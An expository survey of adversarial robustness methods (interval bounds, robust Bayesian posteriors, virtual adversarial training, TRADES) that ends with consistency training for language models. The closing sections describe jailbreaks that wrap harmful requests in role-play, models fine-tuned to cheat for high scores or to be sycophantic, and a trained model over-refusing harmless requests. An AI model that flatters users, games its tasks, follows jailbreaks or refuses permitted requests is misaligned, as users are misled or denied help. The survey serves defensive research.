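Take an input of (0.5, 0.3) with ε = 0.1, and a network with two hidden ReLU neurons:

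- Neuron 1 computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.1. Its centre is 0.1 and its half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the interval is [−0.1, 0.3]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 0.3].
- Neuron 2 computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Its centre is 0.3 and its half-width is again 0.2, so the interval is [0.1, 0.5], which the ReLU leaves alone.
- The score for "cat" is 2h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the neurons' outputs. It lies in [0.2, 1.6].
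- The score for "dog" is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, which lies in [−0.4, 0.3].

If "cat" is the true label, the worst case combines the lowest score for "cat", 0.2, with the highest score for "dog", 0.3. The softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 0.475, compared with 0.711 on the clean input. Since 0.475 is below one half, the method can't prove that the label holds.

The label does hold, because even in the true worst case, at the corner (0.4, 0.2), "cat" has a probability of 0.574. The bound is lower because it combines two scores that cannot occur together. "Cat" scores 0.2 only if neuron 1 outputs 0, and "dog" scores 0.3 only if neuron 1 outputs 0.3. Boxes discard this kind of dependence at every layer. With ε halved to 0.05, the same calculation does prove the label.

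The errors accumulate as the box passes through the network. SABR, a later training method described in *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), reduces these errors by propagating smaller boxes. The smaller boxes no longer cover the whole perturbation set, so propagating them does not by itself prove robustness across that set, but networks trained this way have better clean and certified accuracy.

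### Why the direction of the bound matters

During training, Wicker and colleagues replace p_min(ε) with the interval bound, which is never higher than the true value. If training raises the bound to 0.95 for an image, the true worst-case probability for that image is at least 0.95, whatever attack is used. Because the training loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, the interval method gives an upper bound on the loss (the paper says "lower", apparently by mistake). Reducing that bound therefore limits how large the true loss can be.

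An attack can overestimate the minimum probability that the classifier gives the true label near an input, but it can't underestimate it. For example, projected gradient descent might find a point where this probability is 0.95 and miss another where it is 0.1. Training on such estimates raises the probability at the points the attack finds but may leave the minimum unchanged.

The bound changes which posterior the method computes. It gives the small network above a worst case of 0.475, when the real one is 0.574. Another network with the same real worst case but a tighter bound would receive more posterior weight. Training therefore favours networks whose robustness is easy to prove, as well as networks that are robust. This helps with certification, but how easily a network's robustness can be proved has nothing to do with how well its weights explain the data.

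### Certifying the averaged prediction

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging over many networks, so a proof about one sampled network doesn't certify its prediction. Wicker and colleagues draw N networks from the posterior and run interval bound propagation on each. They average the N lower bounds for the true label and the N upper bounds for each other label. If the true label's average lower bound exceeds every other label's average upper bound, no perturbation within ε can change the averaged prediction's label.

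With two labels and two networks, lower bounds of 0.45 and 0.75 for "cat" average to 0.60, and the upper bounds for "dog" average to 0.40, so the averaged prediction is certified as "cat". The first network alone would have failed certification.

The certificate is conservative not only because the boxes are loose, but also because it is computed from each network's own worst perturbation, while a real attacker has to choose one perturbation for all the networks. In the earlier example, one perturbation pushes two networks in opposite directions, and their average probability for "cat" stays at 0.5. The certificate's lower bound on that average would be at most 0.1, since each network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.1 either before or after the perturbation.

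The proof holds for the particular networks that were sampled. If the system draws new weights for every prediction, it also needs a statistical confidence interval. The certificate for the sampled networks is correct even if the Bayesian inference that produced them was a poor approximation.

### What the experiments found

On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and set ε to 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. They compared five ways of approximating the posterior, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and SWAG. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a sampling method whose draws approach the true posterior if it runs long enough. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that ordinary training passes through.

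With the ordinary likelihood, certified robustness was zero for every method. Estimating the worst case by projected gradient descent raised attack-tested robustness to about 80%, but certified robustness was still zero. With the interval bound, accuracy and attack-tested robustness were similar, and certified robustness reached about 75%, with SWAG giving the best result. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the same format, the best certified robustness was 73%.

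Wicker and colleagues also evaluated all the networks with linear bound propagation, which is tighter but slower, to avoid favouring networks trained with the same bounds used to evaluate them. Interval training roughly doubled the average radius within which they could prove an image safe using a related method, while training on attacks hardly changed it.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network and ε = 1/255, which is one step on the pixel scale and an eighth of the change that Mądry and colleagues allowed. Certified robustness reached about 50%, again with SWAG. Clean accuracy was around 60%, so most of the shortfall from 100% comes from images the networks misclassify without any attack.

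Some methods were very sensitive to λ. With one variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, certified robustness on MNIST rose by about 50 percentage points as λ fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Spreading ε over a continuous distribution instead of two points made the certified results worse.

Sampling was rough even with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the supposed gold standard. For the robust likelihood, it started from a network already fitted by ordinary training, discarded 3 iterations and kept 25 samples. The certificates are still valid, but the results are weak evidence of what the exact robust posterior looks like.

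### Is it still Bayesian?

Wicker and colleagues state that the robust likelihood is a marginal probability and therefore well defined. A likelihood should come from a model whose probabilities for all possible labels add up to one. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on a clean image and between 0.6 and 0.8 within the perturbation set. The worst-case probability is 0.6 if the label is "cat" and 0.2 if the label is "dog", since raising "cat" to 0.8 leaves 0.2 for "dog". These two worst cases add up to 0.8 rather than one.

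With λ = 0.25, the robust likelihoods are 0.625 for "cat" and 0.225 for "dog", which add up to 0.85, or 0.15 short of 1. For two labels the shortfall is always (1 − λ) times the width of the range, so the claim is true only if λ = 1 or the output distribution doesn't change. Averaging over ε can't fix this, because at each positive ε the attacker picks a different image depending on the label.

Rescaling the values to add up to one would remove the penalty for instability, which comes from the missing probability. The worst cases of 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.75 and 0.25, so the unstable network would do better on a "cat" image than it does with no attack. If the probability of "cat" ranged from 0.6 to 1 under attack, its rescaled value would be 1.

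Dividing by the total over *weights* is still possible, so the method does produce a proper distribution over networks. It is a Gibbs posterior, proportional to

prior × exp(−loss),

where the loss need not come from a probability model of the labels. Here it is the negative logarithm of the robust likelihood. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, define their own robust posterior openly in this way. It is the distribution over weights that minimises the expected worst-case loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. They point out that one could also make the likelihood robust first and normalise it afterwards, which would keep standard Bayesian inference but doesn't immediately give a tractable loss.

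The certificates are unaffected, since they concern finished networks. But the posterior's probabilities now represent a trade-off between the prior and a worst-case loss, rather than degrees of belief about which network generated the labels.

### Are Bayesian networks robust without any of this?

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti et al., 2020) argues that an ordinary posterior can be enough for robustness under ideal conditions. Three of its authors went on to work on the robust likelihood, which appeared a year later. The argument starts from the observation that real images fill only a thin surface in the space of all pixel combinations. With unlimited data and a large enough network, every fully trained network gives the same outputs on that surface, and its loss is constant there. Any remaining gradient must point off the surface,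 where no data constrain the network.

They then show that these gradients cancel. For each network whose loss rises in one direction off the surface, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. A flat prior gives both networks the same posterior weight, so the average gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

A zero gradient at an image doesn't guarantee that the prediction is stable at a distance ε from it. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 at the image, but 0.02 a distance ε off the surface in one direction and 0.94 at the same distance in the other. If a second network mirrors the first, their slopes cancel at the image. But a distance ε away on either side, their average is 0.48, so with two labels the prediction has changed. The theorem is about attacks that rely on the gradient at the data. Carbone and colleagues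 acknowledge that its limit is never reached in practice and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to it.

Experiments by Carbone and colleagues seemed to show that the protection carries over. On MNIST, networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept an accuracy of 96% under the fast gradient sign method and 97% under projected gradient descent, with ε = 0.1. Random perturbations of the same size lowered it to 85%. Carbone and colleagues took this to confirm that gradient attacks don't work on such networks. It also means that the networks' accuracy under attack was at most 85%, because a random perturbation is an attack too.

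Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, extended the theory using the fact that infinitely wide Bayesian networks become Gaussian processes, a well-understood family of random functions. They proved that the average gradient can vanish even if every sampled network is vulnerable on its own. They also reported robustness to gradient-free attacks.

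Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the published code and found that the attacks had been faulty. The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses, when a stronger attack takes the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. It also applied the softmax twice, and very large scores caused numerical overflow that set many gradients to zero. With these errors corrected, the robustness on MNIST disappeared:

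| Posterior approximation | Attack | Accuracy as first reported | Accuracy on re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Fast gradient sign | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Projected gradient descent | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | Fast gradient sign | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | Projected gradient descent | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a convolutional network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an accuracy of 99.3% on clean images and 0.6% under projected gradient descent. An ordinary network of the same type had 99.3% and 1.1%. They found no significant difference at smaller values of ε either.

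They dispute the idea that the theorem explains how real networks behave, but not the theorem itself. In the limit, the two ways of computing the gradient agree on the data surface, because all the networks have the same outputs there. For finite networks the two gradients differ, and the difference was evidently enough for an attacker to exploit.

Sampling can still offer a little protection. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who computes a perturbation using one set of sampled networks while the prediction uses another, so the attack points in a slightly wrong direction. Drawing more networks for the attack reduces this error but cannot remove it while the prediction is random. But in Feng and colleagues' experiments, ten sampled networks per attack step were enough to break every model.

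The 80% figure that Wicker and colleagues measured with an attack could be too high if their attack had similar faults. The 75% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from interval bounds, which don't depend on finding a good gradient.

### Treating the attacker as uncertain

The worst-case likelihoods of the labels sum to less than one because the attacker sees the label before choosing a perturbation. In *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) replace this attacker with a probability distribution over altered images, called a stochastic channel. During training, the likelihood of a label is its average probability over the channel. If the channel gives the two extreme points of the earlier example equal probability, "cat" gets a likelihood of 0.7 and "dog" gets 0.3, which add up to one.

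This works only if the channel ignores the true label. Arce and colleagues let some of their training attacks use the label, so the sum can fall short again. Their main algorithm also optimises a simpler lower bound on the Bayesian objective, and they prove that its ideal solution is a Gibbs posterior. In practice, their method is therefore closer to the robust likelihood than the difference in theory suggests.

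The framework shows what older methods assume. If the channel always applies the worst perturbation, the result is the robust posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues. With a flat prior, keeping only the most probable weights under this posterior gives standard adversarial training. *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, a 2018 method by Ye and Zhu, does not fit the framework. It alternates between sampling weights that make the loss small and sampling attacks that make it large. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution has both of these conditional distributions, so the sampler has no valid posterior to converge to.

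Arce and colleagues tested their approach on MNIST using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.0. Fifty steps of projected gradient descent reduced an undefended Bayesian network's accuracy from 96% to 6%. The accuracy of a network trained on a mixture of clean images and several randomised attacks fell from 97% to 70%. They also tested a defence that infers, at prediction time, which clean image the input probably came from. Its accuracy was 89% on clean images and 81% under attack, but it needs the training images for every prediction.

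Conventional adversarial training reached only 14% in the same test. That baseline used one-step attacks, which are weaker than the multi-step attacks Mądry and colleagues train on, so the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. None of these figures is certified, and they can't be compared with the 75% for the robust likelihood because the attacks were limited differently. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, which exceeds the limit of 2.0 here, but that limit allows an attacker to turn several pixels from black to white.

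### Guarantees for data not yet seen

A certificate from interval bound propagation covers one image at a time. Sabanayagam and colleagues instead bound the average loss on new data, using PAC-Bayesian theory, which relates a posterior's expected loss on future data to its loss on the training data. They do this for linear regression, where the worst case has a simple formula. If the prediction is θ·x and an attacker can move x by up to δ in the ℓ2 norm (here δ is the size of the change), the largest possible squared error is

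(|y − θ·x| + δ‖θ‖)².

If the ordinary error is 0.5, ‖θ‖ = 2 and δ = 0.1, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.49. The penalty grows with the size of the coefficients, so the robust posterior puts more probability on smaller ones.

The robust posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary posterior on all seven real datasets, by 0.2% to 2.9%. Its loss on clean data was slightly higher for five of the seven.

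The bounds themselves are harder to use. They hold with a chosen probability over the draw of the training data, but part of each bound does not shrink as the training set grows. They also depend on the noise level and the size of the true coefficients, which a practitioner wouldn't normally know. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested the bounds on synthetic data, where both are known, and concede that the bounds may look conservative. They leave open whether similar bounds can be derived for other models, and a neural network has no comparable formula for its worst case.

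## Penalising change in the output distribution during training

A simpler way to favour stable networks is to train a single network with an added loss penalty that grows with the largest change in its output distribution. Here the output distribution is the softmax distribution of one network with fixed weights. The method needs no sampling over weights and no interval bounds, so it works for large image classifiers and, with some changes, for language models. But the penalty only discourages instability, so the trained network can still have a large violation on one input if that allows gains elsewhere.

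### Local distributional smoothness

Miyato and colleagues define the local distributional smoothness of a network at an input x as

LDS(x) = −max KL(p(·|x)‖p(·|x+r)) over all r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε.

It is zero if no allowed perturbation changes the output distribution, and it becomes more negative as the worst change grows. The stability constraint, measured by KL(old‖new), is therefore the same as LDS(x) ≥ −τ. Virtual adversarial training doesn't fix a τ. It maximises the average over the training set of

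log p(y|x) + λ·LDS(x),

where λ sets how much smoothness counts against fitting the labels.

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack lowers the probability of the true label. Here it moves the output as far as possible from the network's own prediction on the clean input, which acts as a "virtual" label. The smoothness term can therefore also use unlabelled images. A plain network trained on 100 labelled MNIST digits had a test error of 22.0%. Adding the smoothness term, computed on those digits and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones, reduced the error to 2.3%.

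### Finding the worst direction without labels

Computing LDS requires the worst perturbation r. A gradient attack on the KL divergence can't start at the clean input, because the divergence is zero there, its lowest possible value, and so its gradient is zero too. Miyato and colleagues use the next term of the Taylor expansion instead:

KL(p(·|x)‖p(·|x+r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at r = 0. Among all r of length ε, this expression is largest when r points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply. If h is the corresponding eigenvalue, the maximum is ½ε²h.

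For an image with hundreds of pixels, computing the eigenvectors of H at every training step would take far too long. Power iteration avoids this. It starts with a random unit vector d and repeatedly replaces it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along the dominant eigenvector more than the rest, so d gradually turns towards that eigenvector. The method doesn't need H itself either, since for a small number ξ

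Hd ≈ (gradient of the divergence at r = ξd) / ξ,

and ordinary backpropagation computes this gradient. In their experiments one iteration was enough, and the whole penalty cost at most three forward and backward passes through the network.

Logistic regression has a formula for the result. If σ is the probability of the first label, then

penalty ≈ ½ σ(1 − σ) ε²‖θ‖².

With θᵀx = 2, ‖θ‖ = 3 and ε = 0.1, σ is 0.881 and σ(1 − σ) is 0.105, so the penalty is ½ × 0.105 × 0.01 × 9, or about 0.0047. The exact divergence is 0.0051 if the perturbation moves towards the decision boundary, lowering the score from 2 to 1.7, and 0.0044 if it moves away, raising the score to 2.3.

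The quadratic approximation gives these two directions the same divergence, because rᵀHr is the same for r and −r. The random starting vector determines which one power iteration returns. This hardly matters at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 the worst case lowers the score to −1, which changes the label, and has a divergence of 0.83, compared with only 0.24 for the opposite direction. Miyato and colleagues searched values of ε between 1 and 3 for MNIST, so their penalty may often have underestimated the worst change.

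The penalty also differs from the common penalty on large weights. If every weight in the example doubles, the score at x becomes 4 and the penalty falls to 0.0032, because the network is more confident and the decision boundary is as far away as before. At the boundary, where σ = 0.5, the original weights give a penalty of 0.011. The penalty therefore mainly pushes the boundary away from the training inputs.

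When updating the weights, Miyato and colleagues hold the clean prediction fixed and train only the perturbed one to match it, which they found improved accuracy. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) treats their method as a special case of limiting a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. Terjék penalises only the part of this ratio that exceeds a target. The LDS penalty has no target, so reducing the change in output lowers the penalty even when the output is already very stable.

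### Worst directions and random directions

To test whether the choice of direction matters, Miyato and colleagues replaced the worst perturbation with a random one and tuned its size separately. The figures are average test errors on MNIST over ten runs:

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1.11% |
| Random perturbation | 0.84% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0.79% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 0.71% |
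| Virtual adversarial training | 0.64% |

Random perturbations brought a little over half of the improvement. They also had to be much larger, and the search for the best length covered 5 to 15 instead of 1 to 3. The second-order approximation would predict this, since most of a random perturbation has no effect on a linear model's score. In 784 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 0.1 would give an average penalty of about 0.000006 in the logistic example, compared with 0.0047 for the worst one. With ten labels, H has at most nine directions with curvature, so most of a random perturbation still has no effect on the approximate penalty.

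All of these errors are on clean images. Miyato and colleagues wanted better generalisation and did not report accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained with an earlier penalty that used random Gaussian noise. It classified 94.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.15% under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel (about 8 on the 0–255 scale). Smoothing in random directions can help with ordinary test images but offer almost no protection against an attacker.

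### A penalty as a prior

In logarithms, Bayes' theorem adds the log prior to the log likelihood. Miyato and colleagues note that a penalty takes the place of the log prior in this sum. Summed over the training set, theirs corresponds to

prior ∝ exp(−λ × sum of the worst KL divergences).

Training then searches for the single most probable setting of the weights, whereas conditioning or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would produce a distribution over networks.

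This prior is unusual in two ways. It depends on the training inputs, though not on their labels, so collecting more images changes it. It also may not be a proper probability distribution. In logistic regression, if the boundary is more than ε away from every training input, scaling up the weights drives the penalty towards zero. The prior density then approaches its maximum over an infinite range of weights, so its integral is infinite. A proper prior would need another factor that limits the weights.

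Omega's soft predicate also only discourages instability, but the sampler then discards every network that violates the condition. A penalty has no such final step, and it sums divergences across inputs, so a few large violations can add less to the total than many tiny changes. Suppose network A has a worst-case divergence of 0.01 on each of 1,000 training images, while network B has zero on 995 of them and 1.5 on the other five. The sums are 10 for A and 7.5 for B. With λ = 1, the prior gives B e^2.5, or about 12, times the weight it gives A. Under a stability constraint with τ = 0.1, A would pass on every image and B would fail on five.

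A larger λ doesn't help here, since it only increases the odds in favour of B. No finite λ limits the change on a particular image either, because a better fit to other images can always outweigh it. Methods that train under an explicit limit instead adjust the multiplier until the limit holds.

The average penalty limits how many training inputs can be unstable. If the top two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the label can change only when KL(old‖new) is at least 0.368. If the worst-case divergence averages 0.01 over the training set, at most 0.01/0.368, or 2.7%, of the training images can reach that value. This bound holds only if 0.01 is the average of the true maxima, which an attack underestimates. It also does not apply to images outside the training set.

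### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues derived a similar penalty by splitting error under attack into natural error and boundary error. Both are counts of inputs, which gradient descent can't reduce directly, so they looked for smooth upper bounds.

In the two-label case, the sign of a score f(x) determines the label. A correctly classified input adds to the boundary error if some x′ within ε has a score of the opposite sign, or zero, so that f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. Take a decreasing function φ that is at least 1 at zero, such as max(1 − a, 0). For any λ > 0, the quantity

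max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over x′ within ε of x

is then at least 1 for every such input and never negative for the others, so its average is at least the boundary error. Adding a standard bound on the natural error gives an upper bound on the whole error under attack. They prove that no better bound of this kind holds for all data distributions, although for a particular dataset it may be loose.

For more than two labels they replaced φ with cross-entropy, a step they describe as a heuristic. The cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed distributions is their KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean distribution. The entropy doesn't depend on the perturbation, so both versions have the same worst case. Later papers usually write the loss with the KL divergence:

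−log p(y|x) + β·max KL(p(·|x)‖p(·|x+δ)) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This is TRADES, short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". The weight β is 1/λ in the original notation.

The TRADES loss has nearly the same form as the virtual adversarial training loss, but TRADES searches for the worst perturbation with ten or more steps of projected gradient descent instead of one power iteration. The search starts slightly away from the clean image because the penalty's gradient is zero at the clean image itself. The penalty trains both the clean and the perturbed predictions, so it can make the network less confident on clean images as well as more stable.

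Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training compares the network's output on a perturbed image with the true label, whereas the TRADES penalty compares it with the output on the clean image. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the penalty still discourages a different output on the perturbed one, and only the first term of the loss, which uses the true label, corrects the error.

Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent:

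| β | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in accuracy under attack. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to separate.

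Using the larger network from Mądry and colleagues' work, TRADES at β = 6 reached 56.6% accuracy under attack and 84.9% on clean images. Their adversarially trained network scored 47.0% and 87.3% in the same test. TRADES at β = 1 beat it on both measures, with 49.1% and 88.6%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered TRADES's accuracy at β = 6 only from 56.6% to 56.4%. A TRADES entry won a robustness competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, against about 2,000 submissions.

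### When the attack inside the penalty fails

The TRADES penalty measures divergence only at the perturbations its attack finds, so training can reduce it either by making the network stable or by making bad perturbations hard to find. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that the second sometimes happens. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and compared a ten-step gradient attack with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

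| Run | Clean images | Ten-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

The two runs differed only in their random seed. A developer who looked at clean accuracy and accuracy under the gradient attack would have chosen the unstable network, although it was only half as robust as the other under AutoAttack. The gradient-free attack caused most of the loss in robustness, which indicates gradient masking. In some epochs of such runs, the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones.

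Runs were more often unstable when the penalty weight β was small. With β = 1, every run was unstable. With β = 3, seven of ten were unstable at the usual settings, and with β = 6 none was. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also raised the risk. The proposed remedy is to monitor how well the training attack converges and add Gaussian noise to the images when convergence starts to fail.

These results don't show that TRADES usually overstates robustness. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a TRADES network scored 55.9% under a 40-step gradient attack and only slightly lower, 55.2%, under AutoAttack. But a low penalty during training is not evidence that a network meets the stability constraint, even on the training set.

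### KL terms in current robust training

Researchers have since modified TRADES more often than they have abandoned it. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares it with TRADES-AWP from 2020, IKL-AT from 2024 and TRADES-EMFF from 2025. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the TRADES loss with β = 5 and 300 million synthetic images to reach 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. Most of the progress in that line of work since 2019 came from using more data and larger networks while keeping the KL penalty.

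The alternatives have not done much better than TRADES. ADV-COMP-SUM, a loss that *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* derives from a different bound, scored 55.8% under AutoAttack in the comparison above, 0.6 points more than TRADES. *SORA* (2026), which concerns faster adversarial training, still uses TRADES with β = 6 as a baseline. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) moves the KL term into the attack, which maximises the sum of the ordinary loss and the divergence from the clean output.

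TRADES is such a common starting point that AI systems use it too. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design machine-learning methods, Qwen 3.6 Plus had to design a robust training procedure. It produced a TRADES-style loss with a KL weight of 6 that concentrates on the images where the network is most vulnerable. Among the designs from the five models tested, this one did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST.

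Robust training also still reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds a substantial loss when comparing robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture, which rules out differences in design as the explanation.

### Smoothness penalties for language models

A language model is also a classifier. Its input is text, its labels are the tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary, and its output distribution gives the probability that each token comes next. Developers can also fine-tune a language model to sort whole sentences into a few categories.

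Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added a smoothness penalty to this second kind of fine-tuning, and cite both virtual adversarial training and TRADES as predecessors. Text has no pixels to shift slightly, but a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. SMART perturbs the embeddings, so it can keep an ε-ball. Its penalty is the average over the training sentences of

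max [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)] over ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where P and Q are the output distributions for the original embeddings x and the perturbed embeddings x̃. Adding both orders makes the measure symmetric.

In the main experiments, ε was 0.00001, and one gradient step from a random starting point approximated the worst case. A second penalty limited how far the outputs could move between successive versions of the model, to preserve what it had learned before fine-tuning. With both penalties, the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a larger test of a similar kind. Accuracy hardly changed on SST, a test of whether a film review is positive.

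These gains, like those from virtual adversarial training, are on ordinary test data. A change of 0.00001 in an embedding is far too small to turn one word into another, so the penalty doesn't directly protect a model against rewording. Jiang and colleagues' stated aim was to prevent overfitting when labelled data are scarce.

### What replaces the ε-ball

Training a model to be stable under changes to the text itself requires specifying which texts count as equivalent. Splitting the same text into tokens differently gives equivalent inputs without any judgement about meaning. Language models are normally given only one standard split of each text, but the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the text's length, and some can get around a model's safety training. Wolf and Kudriashov (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained models so that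 their outputs agreed across different splits of a prompt. The models became more robust to attacks that use alternative splits but lost some accuracy on benchmarks. Whether the protection extended to other attacks depended on the exact training objective.

The more common option is to write pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an addition that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's opinion. The perturbation set is then a collection of rewritings, with no norm and no obvious boundary. Training averages over the rewritings the developers thought of, rather than searching for the worst one at each step. This makes it closer to the random-perturbation baseline than to TRADES, although some of the rewritings are deliberate attacks.

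### Consistency training at Google DeepMind

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to two problems. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-play scenario, so that the model answers when it would normally refuse. In both cases, the model often responds well to the plain prompt.

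Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model first generates a response y to the plain prompt. Developers then fine-tune it to give the same response to the wrapped prompt, using the loss

−log p(y | wrapped prompt).

This is closely related to the KL penalties for images. If p₀ is the model before fine-tuning and y is a random sample from p₀, the average of this loss is

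KL(p₀(·|plain)‖p(·|wrapped)) + entropy of p₀(·|plain).

The entropy of the plain response distribution doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so BCT reduces the KL divergence from that distribution to the wrapped one. The plain distribution stays fixed, as in virtual adversarial training, but here it comes from the original model throughout, which rules out the trivial solution of making all responses the same.

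Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations instead of its responses. The loss is the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, averaged over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Training diverged when the loss covered every token position.

The training data for sycophancy were multiple-choice questions in which the user states a preference for a wrong answer, and the test questions came from a different benchmark, MMLU. The open-weight model Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its accuracy on unmodified questions rose slightly. The commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 86.0% to 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT.

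For jailbreaks, they kept only the training examples where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs depending on the model. This filter plays a similar role to the search for a worst perturbation, since it selects attacks that work, but it runs once, before training. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with ordinary fine-tuning on responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash:

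| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all of the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. These requests were chosen because they look harmful, so the rate for typical users would be much lower. The refusals resemble the output of a constant classifier, which satisfies a stability constraint perfectly. Every jailbreak pair had a refusal as its target, so a model that refused everything would fit the training data. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would correct this, but they didn't test it. Fine-tuning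 on the older model's responses offered less protection but caused fewer unnecessary refusals, so the evidence is mixed on whether consistency training is the better method for jailbreaks.

In the sycophancy experiments with Gemma 3 4B, training the responses to agree (BCT) increased the distance between activations, and training the activations to agree (ACT) hardly reduced the BCT loss. A constraint on responses therefore can't replace a constraint on activations, or vice versa.

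### Follow-ups in 2026

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested cases where it doesn't, by fine-tuning open-weight models to misbehave in four ways and then applying seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. In models that had learned to cheat on tasks for a high score, BCT reduced the rate of cheating by 48.5 percentage points on average and ACT by 55.2. In models that had learned sycophancy, sycophancy rose by 10.0 points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT, though the effect of BCT varied so much between runs that it could be chance.

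This is consistent with the results of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually gave good answers to plain prompts. The sycophantic models already gave bad answers, and training made them give those answers under more conditions. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from prompt to prompt and strengthens stable ones. However, in their control experiment, fine-tuning a model on its own responses without any consistency step reduced cheating about as well as the five methods that generate new training responses. Consistency itself may therefore explain little of the improvement from those methods.

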